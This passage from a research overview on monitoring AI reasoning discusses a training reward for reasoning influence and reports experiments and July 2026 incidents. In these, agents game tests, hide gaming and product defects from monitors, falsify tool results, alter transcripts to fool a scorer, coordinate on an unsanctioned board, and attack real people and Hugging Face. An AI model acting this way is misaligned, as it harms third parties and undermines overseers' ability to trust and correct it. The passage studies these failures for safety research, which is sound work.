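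r_i = (1 / |o_i|) [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, z_i is a reasoning block, o_i is the output that followed it, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, n is the number of blocks, and π is the probability the model assigns.

Suppose an agent writes one block that names the parser and another that names the lexer. If it edits the parser with probability 0.9 after the parser block and 0.1 after the lexer block, the average is 0.5. For a one-token action, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both blocks, the reward is zero. The formula in effect uses a swap test, like the one in the file-lock study, as a training signal.

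Influence is an imperfect proxy for monitorability. An agent might game its tests every time and admit it every time. If its output were equally probable after every reasoning block, the admission would score zero for influence. It would still help an overseer who didn't already know that the agent games its tests.

The researchers concentrate the reward on the least informative blocks and limit changes to how the model turns a given block into an output. This discourages the model from giving words a private meaning.

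One experiment started with a coding model that had learned to game its tests while hiding this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of gamed solutions before the new training and 37.4% afterward, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the catch rate only to 3.9%. The new training also reduced the share of gamed solutions from 86.3% to 26.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the model gaming its tests less often, though the remaining gaming was easier to detect.

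A customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects improved similarly. It denied defects in 55.6% of relevant cases before training and 24.5% afterward, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The evidence that training made reasoning more influential is mixed. In both of these experiments, reasoning had more effect on the output after training. On three safety benchmarks, monitors used the reasoning to predict unsafe answers more accurately after training, but its measured influence on the answers did not increase.

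Anwar and colleagues also applied Du and colleagues' test of consequential steps. For a model trained to write short reasoning about science questions, the share of traces with at least one consequential step rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also trains for monitorability, but defines success through changes to the input. It counts an intervention as the cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it, which excludes cases where the intervention changed the reasoning but not the outcome. In a long-running agent, that change in reasoning could matter many turns later. Anwar and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future work because scoring alternative continuations would take a lot of compute.

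### Reading motives after two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation organization METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

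The reasoning was especially useful for learning what the agents believed. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. An overseer who saw only their attempts to alter those transcripts might conclude that the agents were hiding from people, but their reasoning mostly concerned the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

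That is good evidence of the goal the agents were describing, but weaker evidence that the stated reason made them join. An agent could have followed the others on the message board and written a reason afterward. To test this, investigators would need to restore an agent to its state just before it joined, remove the reason, and see how often it still took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* states that the investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the activity, so they couldn't run this test on it.

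The amount of text was another obstacle, because even readable reasoning can go unread or be misreported to the people in charge. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts and says they were often unreliable. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, though the falsifications were small and easy to notice.

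The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could go further after its own incident because it could run the model again. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cyber test in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted as it did. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

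The replays are evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, but they don't show that it wanted to cause harm. A model can answer a direct question correctly without that answer affecting its actions in a long task.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but more often stated that they were being tested. Their statements alone don't show whether they were better behaved or held back because they suspected a test. Researchers could resample without the stated suspicion, as in the blackmail study, and check whether the attack rate rises, but a model might still suspect a test without saying so.

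Examining a model's internal state could help detect suspicions that it doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. A translation that mentions a test when the written reasoning doesn't would be a useful warning, but it would need a causal check, like the activation probes discussed earlier.
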